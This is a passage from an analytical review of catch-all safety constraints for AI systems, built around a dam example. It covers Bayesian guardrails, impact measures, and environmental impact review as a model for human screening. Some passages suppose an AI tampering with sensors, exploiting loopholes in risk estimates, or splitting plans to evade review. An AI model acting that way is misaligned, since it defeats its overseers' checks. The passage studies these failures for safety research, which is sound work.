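Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar reasoning to a guardrail, a program that approves or rejects each action another system proposes. They take the specification as given, as a yes-or-no variable called harm. Because the true theory of the world is unknown, the guardrail searches for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic and uses the probability of harm under that theory as an upper bound.

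Suppose the system proposes an unusually large release, the harm is a collapsed riverbank, and four theories began with equal prior probabilities of 0.25. After some data, they stand as follows:

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of collapse | Share of the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.1% | 0.60 / 0.60 = 1.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.2% | 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33 |
| C | 0.08 | 20% | 0.08 / 0.98 = 0.08 |
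| D | 0.02 | 90% | 0.02 / 1.00 = 0.02 |

The guardrail keeps every theory whose share in the last column is at least α. With α = 0.05 it keeps A, B and C, so the bound on harm is 20%. A weighted average over all four theories would give 3.5%, which would pass a 5% threshold.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds simultaneously for every step and every proposed action. The data need not be independent samples. In the example, α = 0.05 gives slightly less than 80% confidence. For 99% confidence, α has to be below 0.0025. The guardrail then keeps theory D as well, and the bound rises to 90%. Requiring more confidence therefore makes the guardrail reject more actions.

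Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail over 10,000 episodes on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold. Each episode allowed up to 25 pulls. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, which kept both explosions and earnings low. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate settings, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. These results support the method only modestly, even though the agent's list of theories always included the true one, which made the test easier. They list several unsolved problems, including how to limit overcaution and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate.

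The set of plausible theories also offers some protection against tampering. Suppose one theory defines harm as the bank collapsing and another defines it as a sensor reporting a collapse. While the sensor works, both theories fit the data equally well, and with a small enough α both are likely to stay in the set. If the theory about the bank itself counts interference with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt.

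*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design that adds the option of not answering. A neural network is trained to estimate how probable statements are, given a fixed body of evidence, with no reward for the effects of its answers. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail compares the odds of harm if it answers with the odds if it does not. If the chance of harm is 1% with the answer and 0.1% without it, the odds rise about tenfold, and a threshold that allowed only a doubling would block the answer. If an answer is blocked, the system can switch to a safe fallback policy.

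Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a predictor that systematically understates harm. If at most one in a million randomly initialized predictors at any given level of accuracy is dangerous, and training makes such predictors at most 100 times more common, the chance of ending up with one is at most 1 in 10,000. The bound depends on those two numbers, and the argument that they are small is informal. The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary errors caused by missing data.

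### Confident models with missing variables

The weakness of this approach is that it measures uncertainty only over the variables a system has, so a model can be confident while omitting something that matters. For example, a plan might release 10 a day through the lower outlet for a week, when the data don't record which outlet the water used. Learned models agree about the volume, the release is in the middle of the calibrated range, the inflow gauge shows nothing unusual, and every theory assigns a low probability to harm. The plan therefore passes every check, even though it harms the fishery.

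Extra data may not help, and can make the system more confident. The 2024 paper on the guardrail notes that if the true theory isn't on the list, the evidence can still concentrate on the theories closest to it. The surviving theories then agree, and the system loses the caution that came from disagreement. The 2026 paper states that its guarantee is relative to the evidence, and its theorems don't establish whether that evidence is enough to recognize the relevant hazards.

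Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, isolate one form of the problem. Suppose the dam's records do list the outlet and the number of young fish, but not the weather, and the operators used the lower outlet only in cool weeks, when it did no damage. The records then fit perfectly with a world where the choice of outlet never affects the fish, and also with one where the lower outlet kills fish in hot weeks. More records would not distinguish the two if the operators kept their habit. Pace and colleagues call this delphic uncertainty and show that it remains even with unlimited data and no randomness in the environment.

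They address this by training several models that all reproduce the records but make different guesses about the hidden factor, then penalizing actions whose value the models disagree about. The method improved results on a simulated sepsis-treatment benchmark and on real hospital records. It would probably flag the lower outlet too, but only because the records in this version include the outlet and the fish.

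Another reply is to keep a "something else" hypothesis, under which an unnamed harm may follow. Ebtekar and Cohen describe a variant of their agent whose models may fail to predict any reward, and the agent treats the gap as −L. It is difficult to decide which actions the hypothesis applies to. If every action carries the same 1% chance of unnamed harm, the hypothesis does not help the system choose between them. It becomes useful only if the chance is higher for unfamiliar actions, and the system has to judge familiarity from its records.

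Widening the set of models to allow any river temperature after any release leads to paralysis, since even the operator's schedule would fail.

Recording a variable is much easier than modeling it. A program can enforce a rule against unprecedented actions at a dam without modeling how releases affect water temperature. From a log of which valves opened and on what dates, it can tell that the lower outlet has never opened, or has never opened in summer. Designers still have to decide which kinds of novelty count, because every action is new in some trivial respect, if only because no two days have exactly the same inflow. Cohen and Hutter limit the conditions that count by how hard they are to compute, and Ebtekar and Cohen by how simple they are to describe.

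Logs can't reveal when a familiar action has become harmful because the surroundings have changed. If a fish farm opens below the dam and draws its water from the river, the operator's usual schedule may begin to do damage even though the valve log shows nothing new.

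## The case for screening and review, as in environmental impact assessment

If a fish farm opens below the dam, a valve log won't record it, but anyone who talks to people along the river will soon hear about it. This suggests using a generic impact test to pick out plans that people should investigate before anyone carries them out, rather than to decide whether a plan is acceptable.

A test that only triggers review can be much cruder than one that bans plans outright. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 plans, 20 of which would cause a harm nobody listed, and a crude test flags 50 plans, including 15 of the harmful ones. If the test is used as a ban, it blocks those 15 along with 35 harmless plans. If it is used as a trigger, all 50 go to reviewers. If the reviewers recognize 12 of the 15 harmful plans and approve the rest, the 35 harmless plans go ahead, but so do 8 harmful ones, compared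 with 5 under the ban. The 5 harmful plans that the test didn't flag go ahead either way.

Governments have used such a trigger for more than half a century. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) was the first federal statute to use the "impact statement" approach, according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, an overview by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). Congress could not list every effect that a highway, dam or pipeline might have, which is a version of the problem that catch-all constraints address.

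### The American procedure, step by step

Suppose a federal agency owns the reservoir and wants to let the AI system choose both the releases and the outlets. Under Congress's *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, as amended to 2025, the proposal could go through four steps:

1. The agency asks whether the proposal is a "major Federal action" at all. The act covers what federal agencies do, fund or permit, so it doesn't reach a private dam that needs nothing from them.
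2. The agency checks for a categorical exclusion, a type of action that normally has no significant effect. If the proposal fits one, the agency writes no environmental document.
3. If a significant effect isn't reasonably foreseeable, or nobody knows whether the effect is significant, the agency writes an environmental assessment of at most 75 pages. This ends in a finding of no significant impact or a decision to prepare a full statement.
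4. If a significant effect is reasonably foreseeable, the agency writes an environmental impact statement. The limit is 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex proposals, and the normal deadline is two years.

The full statement has to cover the proposal's foreseeable effects, its unavoidable harms, and any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of federal resources. It also has to compare the proposal with alternatives, including taking no action, and since 2023 it has had to describe the environmental harm that inaction would do. Deviation measures for AI, by contrast, assign no penalty to the baseline. When the agency announces that it will prepare a statement, it must ask the public for relevant information as well as opinions. An angler who remembers a cold summer release could then point out the effect on water temperature, even if nobody at the agency had thought of it.

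The act sets no limit on environmental harm. An agency can publish an honest statement predicting the loss of the fishery and then approve the plan. The introduced text of the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), the permitting bill that became law in December, stated that NEPA prescribes a procedure and mandates no particular outcome. NEPA therefore isn't a safety specification in the formal sense, since no plan can fail it for having harmful effects. It requires agencies to examine those effects and leaves the decision to officials, voters and other laws.

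Congress never defined "significantly". From 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office, told agencies to weigh the setting and intensity of an effect, and listed ten factors for judging intensity. Some of them resemble constraints that AI researchers later proposed. An effect could be significant even if the agency thought it beneficial on balance, much as AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. Highly uncertain or unknown risks also made an effect more likely to be significant, much as a predictability constraint counts them against an action.

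Categorical exclusions exempt most actions from detailed review. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office reported CEQ's estimate that about 95% of NEPA analyses were categorical exclusions, less than 5% were assessments, and less than 1% were full statements. CEQ could only estimate these shares because most agencies didn't routinely count their exclusions. The figures also don't show how many excluded actions later did harm, which is what a designer copying the system would most want to know.

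For the dam, an exclusion for "changes to the release schedule within existing limits" would let the lower-outlet plan through without review. The 1978 rules guarded against this by requiring agencies to look again at a normally excluded action in extraordinary circumstances. Spawning season might qualify, but only if somebody at the agency connected it to the plan.

*NEPA after 50* gives a mean of 4.9 years for a full environmental impact statement, from the notice of intent to the final statement, although the most common duration was two to three years. The mean overstates how long the analysis takes, because it includes delays from funding problems, changed priorities and other permits.

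### Lists and criteria in the European Union

The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment, adopted in 1985 and now Directive 2011/92/EU, relies more on lists. Projects in Annex I always need an assessment. They include new dams that hold back more than 10 million cubic meters of water, and the 500-million reservoir would hold fifty times that amount. For projects in Annex II, which include smaller dams and many changes to existing projects, each country decides whether to require an assessment case by case, by fixed thresholds, or by both.

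Annex III lists what authorities must consider when they screen an Annex II project. It covers the project's size and other characteristics, the sensitivity of the location, and the likely effects, including their probability, duration and reversibility. The authority has to publish its reasons whichever way it decides.

Lists are predictable, and a computer could check a threshold like 10 million cubic meters without a model of the river. But a list covers only the kinds of project its drafters had in mind. In a 2011 case about Brussels Airport, the EU's Court of Justice held that renewing an operating permit is not a "project" if it involves no works or other physical changes to the site. Switching between the dam's existing outlets involves no construction, so the AI system's cold-water plan might never be screened under this directive, though other European laws on water and habitats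 could still apply. The American wording is vaguer and covers changes in operation more easily, but it leads to more argument about what it means.

### Many small effects, and one project in pieces

A test that examines one proposal at a time can approve a series of small harms that add up to a large one. Suppose the river below the dam carries 10 units of water a day, and eight farms each apply to pump out 1. Each application would take a tenth of the flow, which a reviewer might reasonably call insignificant, but together they would leave the river with 2 units. A formal specification that evaluates each pump alone has the same problem unless its world model includes the other seven. A daily limit on deviation has it too, because a system can drift far from the baseline in small steps.

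CEQ's 1978 rules dealt with this through cumulative impact, the effect of an action added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever takes them. Such impacts could result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions" over time. Under this definition, a reviewer assessing the eighth pump would have to count the first seven. The rule also required agencies to predict what other people would do, which is hard, and agencies and courts argued about how far ahead agencies' predictions had to reach.

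CEQ repealed the definition in its July 2020 rule and restored it in April 2022. CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) describes the sequence of rules, which ended when CEQ withdrew all of them. Over six years, the same eight pumps could have counted together, then separately, then together again, and finally in whatever way each agency's procedures allowed.

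Splitting is the deliberate version of the same problem, in which a developer divides one project so that every piece falls below a threshold. Under the 1978 US rules, breaking an action into small parts could not make it insignificant. The European Court of Justice reached a similar position in *Commission v Ireland* (1999). Ireland had exempted peat extraction on less than 50 hectares, and no peat project had ever needed an assessment even though machines were steadily destroying valuable bogs. The Court held that a threshold based on size alone was unlawful because it ignored the nature and location of projects and their cumulative effect, and that developers must not be able to defeat the directive's purpose by splitting projects.

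Five years later the court applied the same reasoning to a railway. Spain argued that a 13-kilometer section of track needed no assessment because it was not a long-distance line. The section was part of a line of about 250 kilometers between Valencia and Tarragona. The court rejected Spain's argument, which would have let any country avoid assessment by building a long line in short sections.

Both judgments rest on the purpose of the rule. Judges could see that two adjacent 49-hectare peat cuttings were the kind of project the directive was meant to catch, even though each complied with the Irish threshold. A verifier given the threshold would correctly report that both complied. An AI system that is rewarded for finishing quickly, and loses time whenever a plan goes to review, has the same incentive as the developer to divide its work, and it can search far more ways of doing so.

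### How far to follow the effects

Somebody also has to decide how far to trace a project's effects. Two supreme courts recently reached opposite conclusions on this question in cases about oil.

In *Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court considered a plan to expand oil drilling at a site in southern England. The developer had assessed greenhouse gases from the site but not from burning the oil. By three votes to two, the court held that the assessment had to include those emissions, because everyone agreed that the oil would inevitably be burned. It contrasted this with making steel, which might go into many products with different uses, so any estimate of later emissions would be guesswork.

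The US case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had faulted the federal railway regulator for not analyzing the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Supreme Court reversed 8–0 in May 2025, holding that NEPA did not require the regulator to consider projects separate in time or place from the railway. Only five justices joined the majority opinion, which called for judicial "Deference" to agencies' reviews, as Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) reports.

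The rulings don't directly contradict each other, because the British oil came from the project under review, while the American drilling and refining would be other companies' projects, regulated by other agencies. But the choice between following a chain of effects and cutting it off made a very large difference in both cases, and neither court could have settled it by measuring anything. Anyone who writes a formal limit on an AI system's "effects" has to make the same choice when building the world model.

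### American law in late 2026

American environmental review has become much narrower in under two years. CEQ withdrew its rules through an interim rule in February 2025 and made the withdrawal final on January 8, 2026. It reasoned that it might lack the authority to bind other agencies after President Trump revoked the 1977 order on which the rules rested. According to the law firm Pillsbury, each agency's own procedures are now the main operating framework. Under nonbinding guidance from September 2025, agencies need not analyze the effects of other projects separate in time or place, according to Harvard EELP's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026).

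Congress then rewrote the statute. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act passed the House by 249 votes to 176 on December 1, 2026, and the president signed it two days later. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) sets out the main changes to lawsuits:

- Challengers have 150 days to sue over a review. Before, they had up to six years.
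- A court that finds a review inadequate can only send it back for correction, and the project may go ahead in the meantime.
- Only people who raised an issue during the comment period, and who allege direct harm, can sue over it. This applies to projects whose comment periods fall after the signing.

The act also reduces the number of projects that get a detailed review. The bill the Senate passed created new categorical exclusions. *BAAJA and NEPA* (Johansson, 2026) gives examples from a Congressional Research Service analysis, including geothermal tests, certain gas pipeline activities and small infrastructure repairs costing less than $10 million. The bill also narrowed the definition of a major federal action. *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, a committee document from Senate ENR and EPW Democrats, mentions an exclusion for federally funded broadband lines along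 routes that agencies have already analyzed.

As introduced, the bill also limited which effects a full statement covers. According to *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review* (Waters, 2026), agencies would leave out effects that were speculative, separated by time or place, or related to other projects. At the dam, a full statement would probably still cover dead fish eggs just below the lower outlet, but a lawyer could argue that the limits exclude a town's lost fishing income two years later.

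Supporters wanted to end long delays, which are documented in two studies cited by Joule Post. A Breakthrough Institute review of 387 appeals court decisions from 2013 to 2022 found that agencies won 71% of challenges to energy projects, but litigation delayed the projects by 3.9 years on average. A Resources for the Future study found that solar and wind projects that faced a challenge took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 months for the rest. Opponents probably challenge the most contentious projects, so the lawsuits don't account for all of that 15-month difference.

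In a November memo, *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), David Bookbinder argues that agencies will put minimal effort into reviews once a flawed review can no longer stop a project. He also objects to a provision that frees agencies from considering research published after they announce a review, even if someone submits it before comments close. This second point may matter more for unlisted harms. If a biologist showed during the review that cold water was killing fish eggs, the agency would have no duty to consider the finding.

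Environmental groups had lost all eighteen NEPA cases at the Supreme Court, according to *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*. Their influence came from the lower courts, where a judge could halt a project, and the new act removes that power.

### Whether the predictions come true

Few environmental impact assessments have been checked against what happened afterwards. Lincoln Smith (1991) complained in *Environmental impact assessment* that scientists who assess effects on aquatic life usually have to predict them without testing the predictions later. More recently, *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the professional institute for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, could still cite only a handful of attempts to verify accuracy.

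Ralf Buckley's 1991 Australian study is the best-known attempt to check the accuracy of predictions in environmental impact statements. Buckley reviewed 181 statements, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's Assessing the Assessments*, and found that testable, quantified predictions were 44% accurate on average. Accuracy was lower where the real impact was worse than predicted (33%) than where it was the same or milder (53%).

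A British audit reached a more favorable result. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* examined 865 predictions from 28 projects, using site visits, interviews and documents. The auditors could check 488 of them and judged 383 (79%) accurate or nearly accurate. The two studies measure different things, since Buckley averaged how close each predicted number came to the actual one, while the British auditors counted predictions that were close enough. The 79% also excludes the 377 predictions that the auditors could not check. With those included, only 44% were judged accurate or nearly accurate.

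*Environmental auditing*, an audit of artificial waterways in Western Australia, also reported encouraging accuracy but lacked some of the monitoring data it needed. The ecologist Joanne Treweek, quoted in *Canadian Consulting Engineer*, thinks the lack of monitoring makes ecological assessment useless for regulation. That seems too harsh given the British results, but it is fair to say of any review whose predictions nobody checks. Canada's 1992 assessment act tried to correct this with follow-up programs. Storey's *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EA* describes these as checking both the predictions and the measures meant to reduce harm.

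All these audits check whether the predictions in a statement came true, so they miss harms that no statement mentioned. They therefore provide little evidence about how often reviewers miss an effect completely, which is the risk that a catch-all constraint is meant to cover.

The closest thing to a measurement of omissions comes from the Olympic Dam mine in South Australia. *A Retrospective View of the Quality of the Fauna Component* (Read, 1994) compares the animals recorded there over ten years of monitoring with those in the project's impact statement. The statement had confirmed or predicted more than 95% of the amphibian, reptile and bird species. It did less well on mammals, whose populations were sparse and prone to sudden booms. The literature review had been essential, but the pilot field survey was of little value.

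Experts who draw on existing knowledge can list nearly all the birds and reptiles at a site, many more than most world models contain. But the study covers only one site and well-known groups of animals, and listing species doesn't identify the ways a project could hurt them.

### What reviewers have and a proof checker lacks

People can add effects that an impact review initially left out. If an agency reviewing a dam overlooks river temperature, an angler can write in, a fisheries biologist can recognize the problem from another dam, or a lawsuit can force the agency to address it. Formal verification has no comparable way to add a variable missing from the verifier's world model.

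Public comment depends on people noticing a proposal and knowing enough to object, and it can draw many submissions that add little information. CEQ received about 108,385 submissions on the withdrawal of its rules, of which roughly 90,123 were form letters and 457 were unique comments. None of the submissions changed its conclusion. That dispute was about legal authority, where local knowledge matters less than it would for a dam, so it is only weak evidence about comments on projects.

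Experts work within limits too. Under the 2025 text of NEPA, an agency choosing the level of review has to commission new research only if it is essential to a reasoned choice and the cost and time are not unreasonable. If nobody had measured the water temperature at the bottom of the reservoir, the agency might well be allowed to choose without measuring it.

Litigation makes agencies more careful, but it also makes their documents longer. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court complained that "litigation-averse agencies" were taking more and more time and writing longer and longer environmental impact statements. Legal Planet's *Whither Permitting Reform for NEPA?* (2026) attributes part of the growth in the scope of reviews to the risk of a lawsuit, and points out that page limits don't reduce that risk. Some of the extra pages presumably protected only the agency. But without the risk of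 a lawsuit, an agency that would rather not know about a project's environmental effects, such as harm to fish, has less reason to investigate them.

For an AI system, part of this procedure could be formal. The designers could write an exclusion that covers releases between 8 and 12 a day, through the upper outlet, at times of year when the operator has released similar amounts. A verifier could prove that a plan fits the exclusion, and people would review every other plan. A fisheries biologist would therefore see the lower-outlet plan. Someone would still have to reconsider the exclusion as conditions on the river changed.

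People have time to review a weekly reservoir plan this way, but not the thousands of actions an agent might take in a day, unless exclusions cover nearly all of them. In Besanson's purchasing simulation, the system referred 160 of every 1,000 orders to people, a far higher share than the roughly 5% of federal actions that exclusions don't cover. At ten minutes each, those referrals would take a reviewer about 27 hours. Tired reviewers tend to approve things, and the opening example, in which reviewers caught 12 of 15 harmful plans, depended on their paying attention.

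The agency's independence also matters. NEPA lets a project's sponsor draft its own assessment or impact statement under the agency's supervision, but the agency must evaluate the draft independently and take responsibility for it. An AI system could likewise draft the assessment of its own plan, perhaps quickly and well. The reviewers would then need their own sources of information about the river, because they could not tell from the draft alone that it had left out the outlet.

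## The case that no generic constraint can replace missing content

Public comment works because someone, such as an angler, can name a variable that the draft left out. Critics of generic constraints think every real fix likewise requires a person to notice the missing variable and add it to the model and the specification. In their view, a generic limit either overlooks what matters or covers it only because a designer already knew to include it.

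### What counts as a small footprint

Work on low-impact AI rests on the hope that "have fewer side effects" is simpler than "have no bad side effects", and simple enough for a system to learn from a manageable amount of training. In Arbital's *Low impact*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody yet knows how to state the simpler rule, and lists difficulties that anyone who tries should expect.

Chaos is one problem for generic impact penalties. Every action eventually changes the weather, so a measure that counts displaced air molecules gives every action close to the maximum penalty. If that maximum is 0.5 and every action reaches it, a plan that scores 0.8 on the task nets 0.3, while a plan that scores 0.9 by causing a hurricane nets 0.4, so the system causes the hurricane. A much heavier penalty would only stop it from acting at all. Yudkowsky worries most about the timing. A system with a crude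 understanding of cause and effect would think that most actions affect very little, so it would behave well in training, but its penalty would stop working once it learned better physics, perhaps when it was already too capable to shut down.

The usual reply is to compare forecasts instead of outcomes, as Armstrong and Levinstein do. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities after averaging over every disturbance that the AI did not cause, though they knew of no implementation. Yudkowsky worries that this might permit a system to release a poison as long as it can't foresee who will be hurt. Formal verification handles the timing problem better, because the verifier calculates deviation in a world model that doesn't change as the AI learns. But the measure covers only what that model contains.

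Another difficulty is that a low-impact constraint can count the good effects of success as impact to be avoided. A cure for cancer lowers hospital incomes and raises the world's population, and a system that tried to cancel those effects might kill people to keep the death rate steady. The designers could exempt everything that follows from completing the task, but then a system told to paint cars pink could use self-replicating paint that later consumes bystanders. Yudkowsky considers exempting only typical consequences, since most ways of painting a car lead people to notice the color and few lead to runaway paint. That rule fails for a system told to shut down a nuclear plant, because nobody wants it to release a typical amount of radioactivity. He leaves open whether any rule can separate acceptable effects from unacceptable ones without referring to what people want.

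Stuart Armstrong noticed a problem with systems that back each other up. Suppose two AI systems each release 7 units a day from the reservoir, and each will release 14 if the other stops. If either one did nothing, the total would still be 14, so each one's measured deviation is zero. Together they release 98 units in a week instead of the operator's 70, which leaves the reservoir 28 units lower than the operator's schedule would, though the deviation limit set earlier allowed only 5. A verifier can avoid this by treating the two as one system and comparing it with a week in which neither runs, but only if its model includes both.

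Yudkowsky also describes how a flawed measure could still be useful. For a narrow task, people could approve the few welcome side effects by hand and limit the rest. Or, instead of forbidding large effects, the system could rank a plan's effects by size and report every large one to its operators, who would judge which are acceptable. The measure must still detect every large effect, and a reservoir model that omits the outlets would fail to report the cold water.

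### Telling good changes from bad ones

A measure of size alone can rank the worse of two plans higher. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each unit of waste, whatever the waste consists of. Suppose one reaction makes 100 tons of product and 10 tons of mostly toxic waste, while another makes 100 tons of product and 30 tons of harmless oxygen. If each ton of product adds 1 point and each ton of waste subtracts λ points, the toxic reaction scores 100 − 10λ and the clean one 100 − 30λ. The toxic reaction scores higher than the clean one for every positive λ, and once λ passes 10, shutting down the plant scores higher than either. A hard limit of 20 tons of waste also fails, because it permits the toxic reaction and forbids the clean one.

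Lindner and colleagues add that a penalty on all change would discourage a system from removing carbon dioxide from the air even if it could do so for free. AUP can distinguish good effects from bad ones through its choice of value functions, but the designer then has to find value functions that are roughly right in every state. Lindner and colleagues regard this as an open problem, as prone to error as writing the original reward.

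Defenders can reply that the 20-ton limit, though a poor guide to choosing between reactions, still caps the plant's poison emissions whichever reaction it uses. Without the limit, the plant might emit thousands of tons. How much protection the limit gives depends on the substance. Twenty tons of a mild irritant may be tolerable, but a few grams of some toxins would be a disaster.

Victoria Krakovna, first author of the paper on relative reachability, a leading measure of side effects, has largely accepted the criticism. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked her whether a measure of side effects could be independent of what humans want. His example was deliberately causing a hurricane that hits a major city, which seems to differ from other effects mainly in how much people care about it. Krakovna answered that it was "probably not possible" to build a measure that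 is both value-agnostic and useful in the intended way.

### Shah's three requirements

Krakovna credited the point to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who had described it as a conflict between three requirements. An impact measure should not depend on human values, should prevent every catastrophic plan, and should leave the AI able to do useful work. Shah doubts that any measure can meet all three.

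A constraint can easily be both neutral and safe if it doesn't have to allow useful work. For example, if a task can earn at most 1 point and every action except doing nothing carries a penalty of 2, the system will never do anything. Shah used AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, to show how neutrality and safety conflict once useful work is allowed. If people had valued human superiority at Go above almost everything else, building AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, even though it barely changed the physical world.

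A value-neutral measure that is safe for every conceivable set of values can't permit any departure from the baseline. Suppose it permitted one, such as releasing 11 units a day instead of 10. Some conceivable people would consider exactly that release the worst event possible, and the measure would still permit it because it ignores what people value.

The proof tells us little about actual people, whose values are much more predictable than that. It is an empirical question whether the disasters they fear all involve large changes by some neutral measure. Alex Turner, who developed AUP, replied that nobody had yet described a terrible outcome with a low objective impact, and warned that "it can't be done" is easy to confuse with "I don't see how to do it". Shah agreed that he had no proof but thought the argument strong enough that anyone proposing a measure should explain why the argument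 doesn't apply to it. Turner later called Shah's three requirements about right, though he could agree with them and still think a measure could meet them.

Gradual change is a harder case for Turner than Go. If AI systems speed up economic and political change until people can no longer follow or steer it, the bad outcome may involve no more change than the good one people hoped for. Turner answered that limiting each system keeps any one of them from changing the world much, which should slow things down. That seems right for a handful of systems, but with thousands of them, the changes each is allowed to make add up.

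Defenders of a catch-all constraint can also reject Shah's requirement that the impact measure alone rule out every scenario in which humanity dies out. A catch-all constraint at a dam works alongside a domain-specific limit on volume, a monitor and a human operator, so it doesn't have to prevent every catastrophe by itself. It doesn't have to be perfectly neutral either, since choosing to limit the daily release already reflects some idea of what people downstream care about.

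### What happens to things an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models mathematically what happens when an objective omits things a person wants. In the model, the world has L attributes, and the person wants more of each. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, keeps the attributes from all being high at once, as a limited budget would, and each attribute k has a lowest possible value bₖ. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot increases its value as far as it can.

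"Consequences of Misaligned AI" first proves that if the robot's efforts settle at some state s\*, every attribute k that the objective leaves out ends at its minimum value, so s\*ₖ = bₖ. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

Reaching the minimum might be harmless if the minimum is not very bad, but their second theorem gives the conditions under which it is disastrous. For any level of well-being u, however low, full optimization leaves the person at or below u if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete objective exactly when, for each u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. It is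 sufficient, for example, that the attributes contribute separately to both well-being and cost, that each additional unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of the resource, and that the benefit per unit of resource never rises and shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows.

Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The starting values below are invented, and each attribute has a minimum of zero.

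| Situation | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Robot maximizes revenue and engagement | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Same objective, but the robot must leave the other two unchanged | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Robot may change only revenue and well-being | 5 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| Then it may change only engagement and diversity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

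If the robot trades the attributes off evenly, the total climbs to 20 and then falls to 14.1, below where it began. A designer watching the early results would think the objective was working. Holding the omitted attributes constant prevents the loss, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every gain in the objective is then a real gain, provided the objective matches true value while those attributes are fixed. In this example, it also prevents any gain, because diversity and well-being already use nearly all the resources. The last two rows show their best method, in which a person repeatedly chooses which attributes the robot may trade while the rest stay fixed. They prove that this converges on the best possible state.

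The paper therefore supports impact limits as much as it supports their critics, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe their results as a theoretical justification for avoiding impact. But the robot has to hold constant what they call a "presumably large and unknown set of attributes", which they expect to remain hard to do reliably. In their model, the omitted attributes are missing from the objective but present in the state of the world, so the robot can meaningfully be told to leave them alone. The reservoir's daily release is one such attribute. River temperature is missing from both the specification and the world model, so a verifier has no variable to hold constant.

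The theorems also depend on a robot that keeps improving its score because no level counts as good enough. A reviewer on the NeurIPS page for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) summarized the main result as roughly that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad, but the theorem also identifies when the agent is sure to end up there. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, by contrast, requires specifications that a system can satisfy completely, and a controller that stops once the volume is in range has no reason to drain everything else. It can still do harm through indifference, which is a different mechanism from the one in the theorem. For example, using the lower outlet ruins the spawning season even though the controller gains nothing from it.

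### Whether harm can be specified at all

Adding the missing variable is the critics' own remedy, and Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that nobody can ever finish adding variables. The argument uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a quantity is, and mutual information, which measures how much of that uncertainty disappears when one knows something else. If O is the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless and S is a system's specification, Young's central theorem is

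I(O; S) < H(O)

Here H(O) is the entropy of the true classification and I(O; S) is the information the specification shares with it. Suppose people's judgments about medical triage cases have an entropy of 0.8 bits, and the specification's answers share 0.4 bits with them. The specification is then missing half the information. Young proposes the ratio I(O; S)/H(O) as a measure of how well a system is aligned.

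The proof sketch has two steps. The first is that O contains information that S lacks because O is external to the system. The second is that a perfect specification would contain all the information in O, so no specification is perfect. The first step assumes what the theorem is meant to establish, since something outside a system can still be described completely. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and writes down the result. The outcome has an entropy of 1 bit, and the note shares all of it, even though the coin is external to the paper.

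In a later paper, Young adds the condition that H(O) is greater than zero and appeals to the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing data can't create information about its source. That result shows only that I(O; S) is at most H(O). The coin example satisfies the added condition, yet I(O; S) equals H(O). Young also proposes testing the weaker inequality by measuring how much people disagree, but it holds for any two quantities, so no measurement could contradict it.

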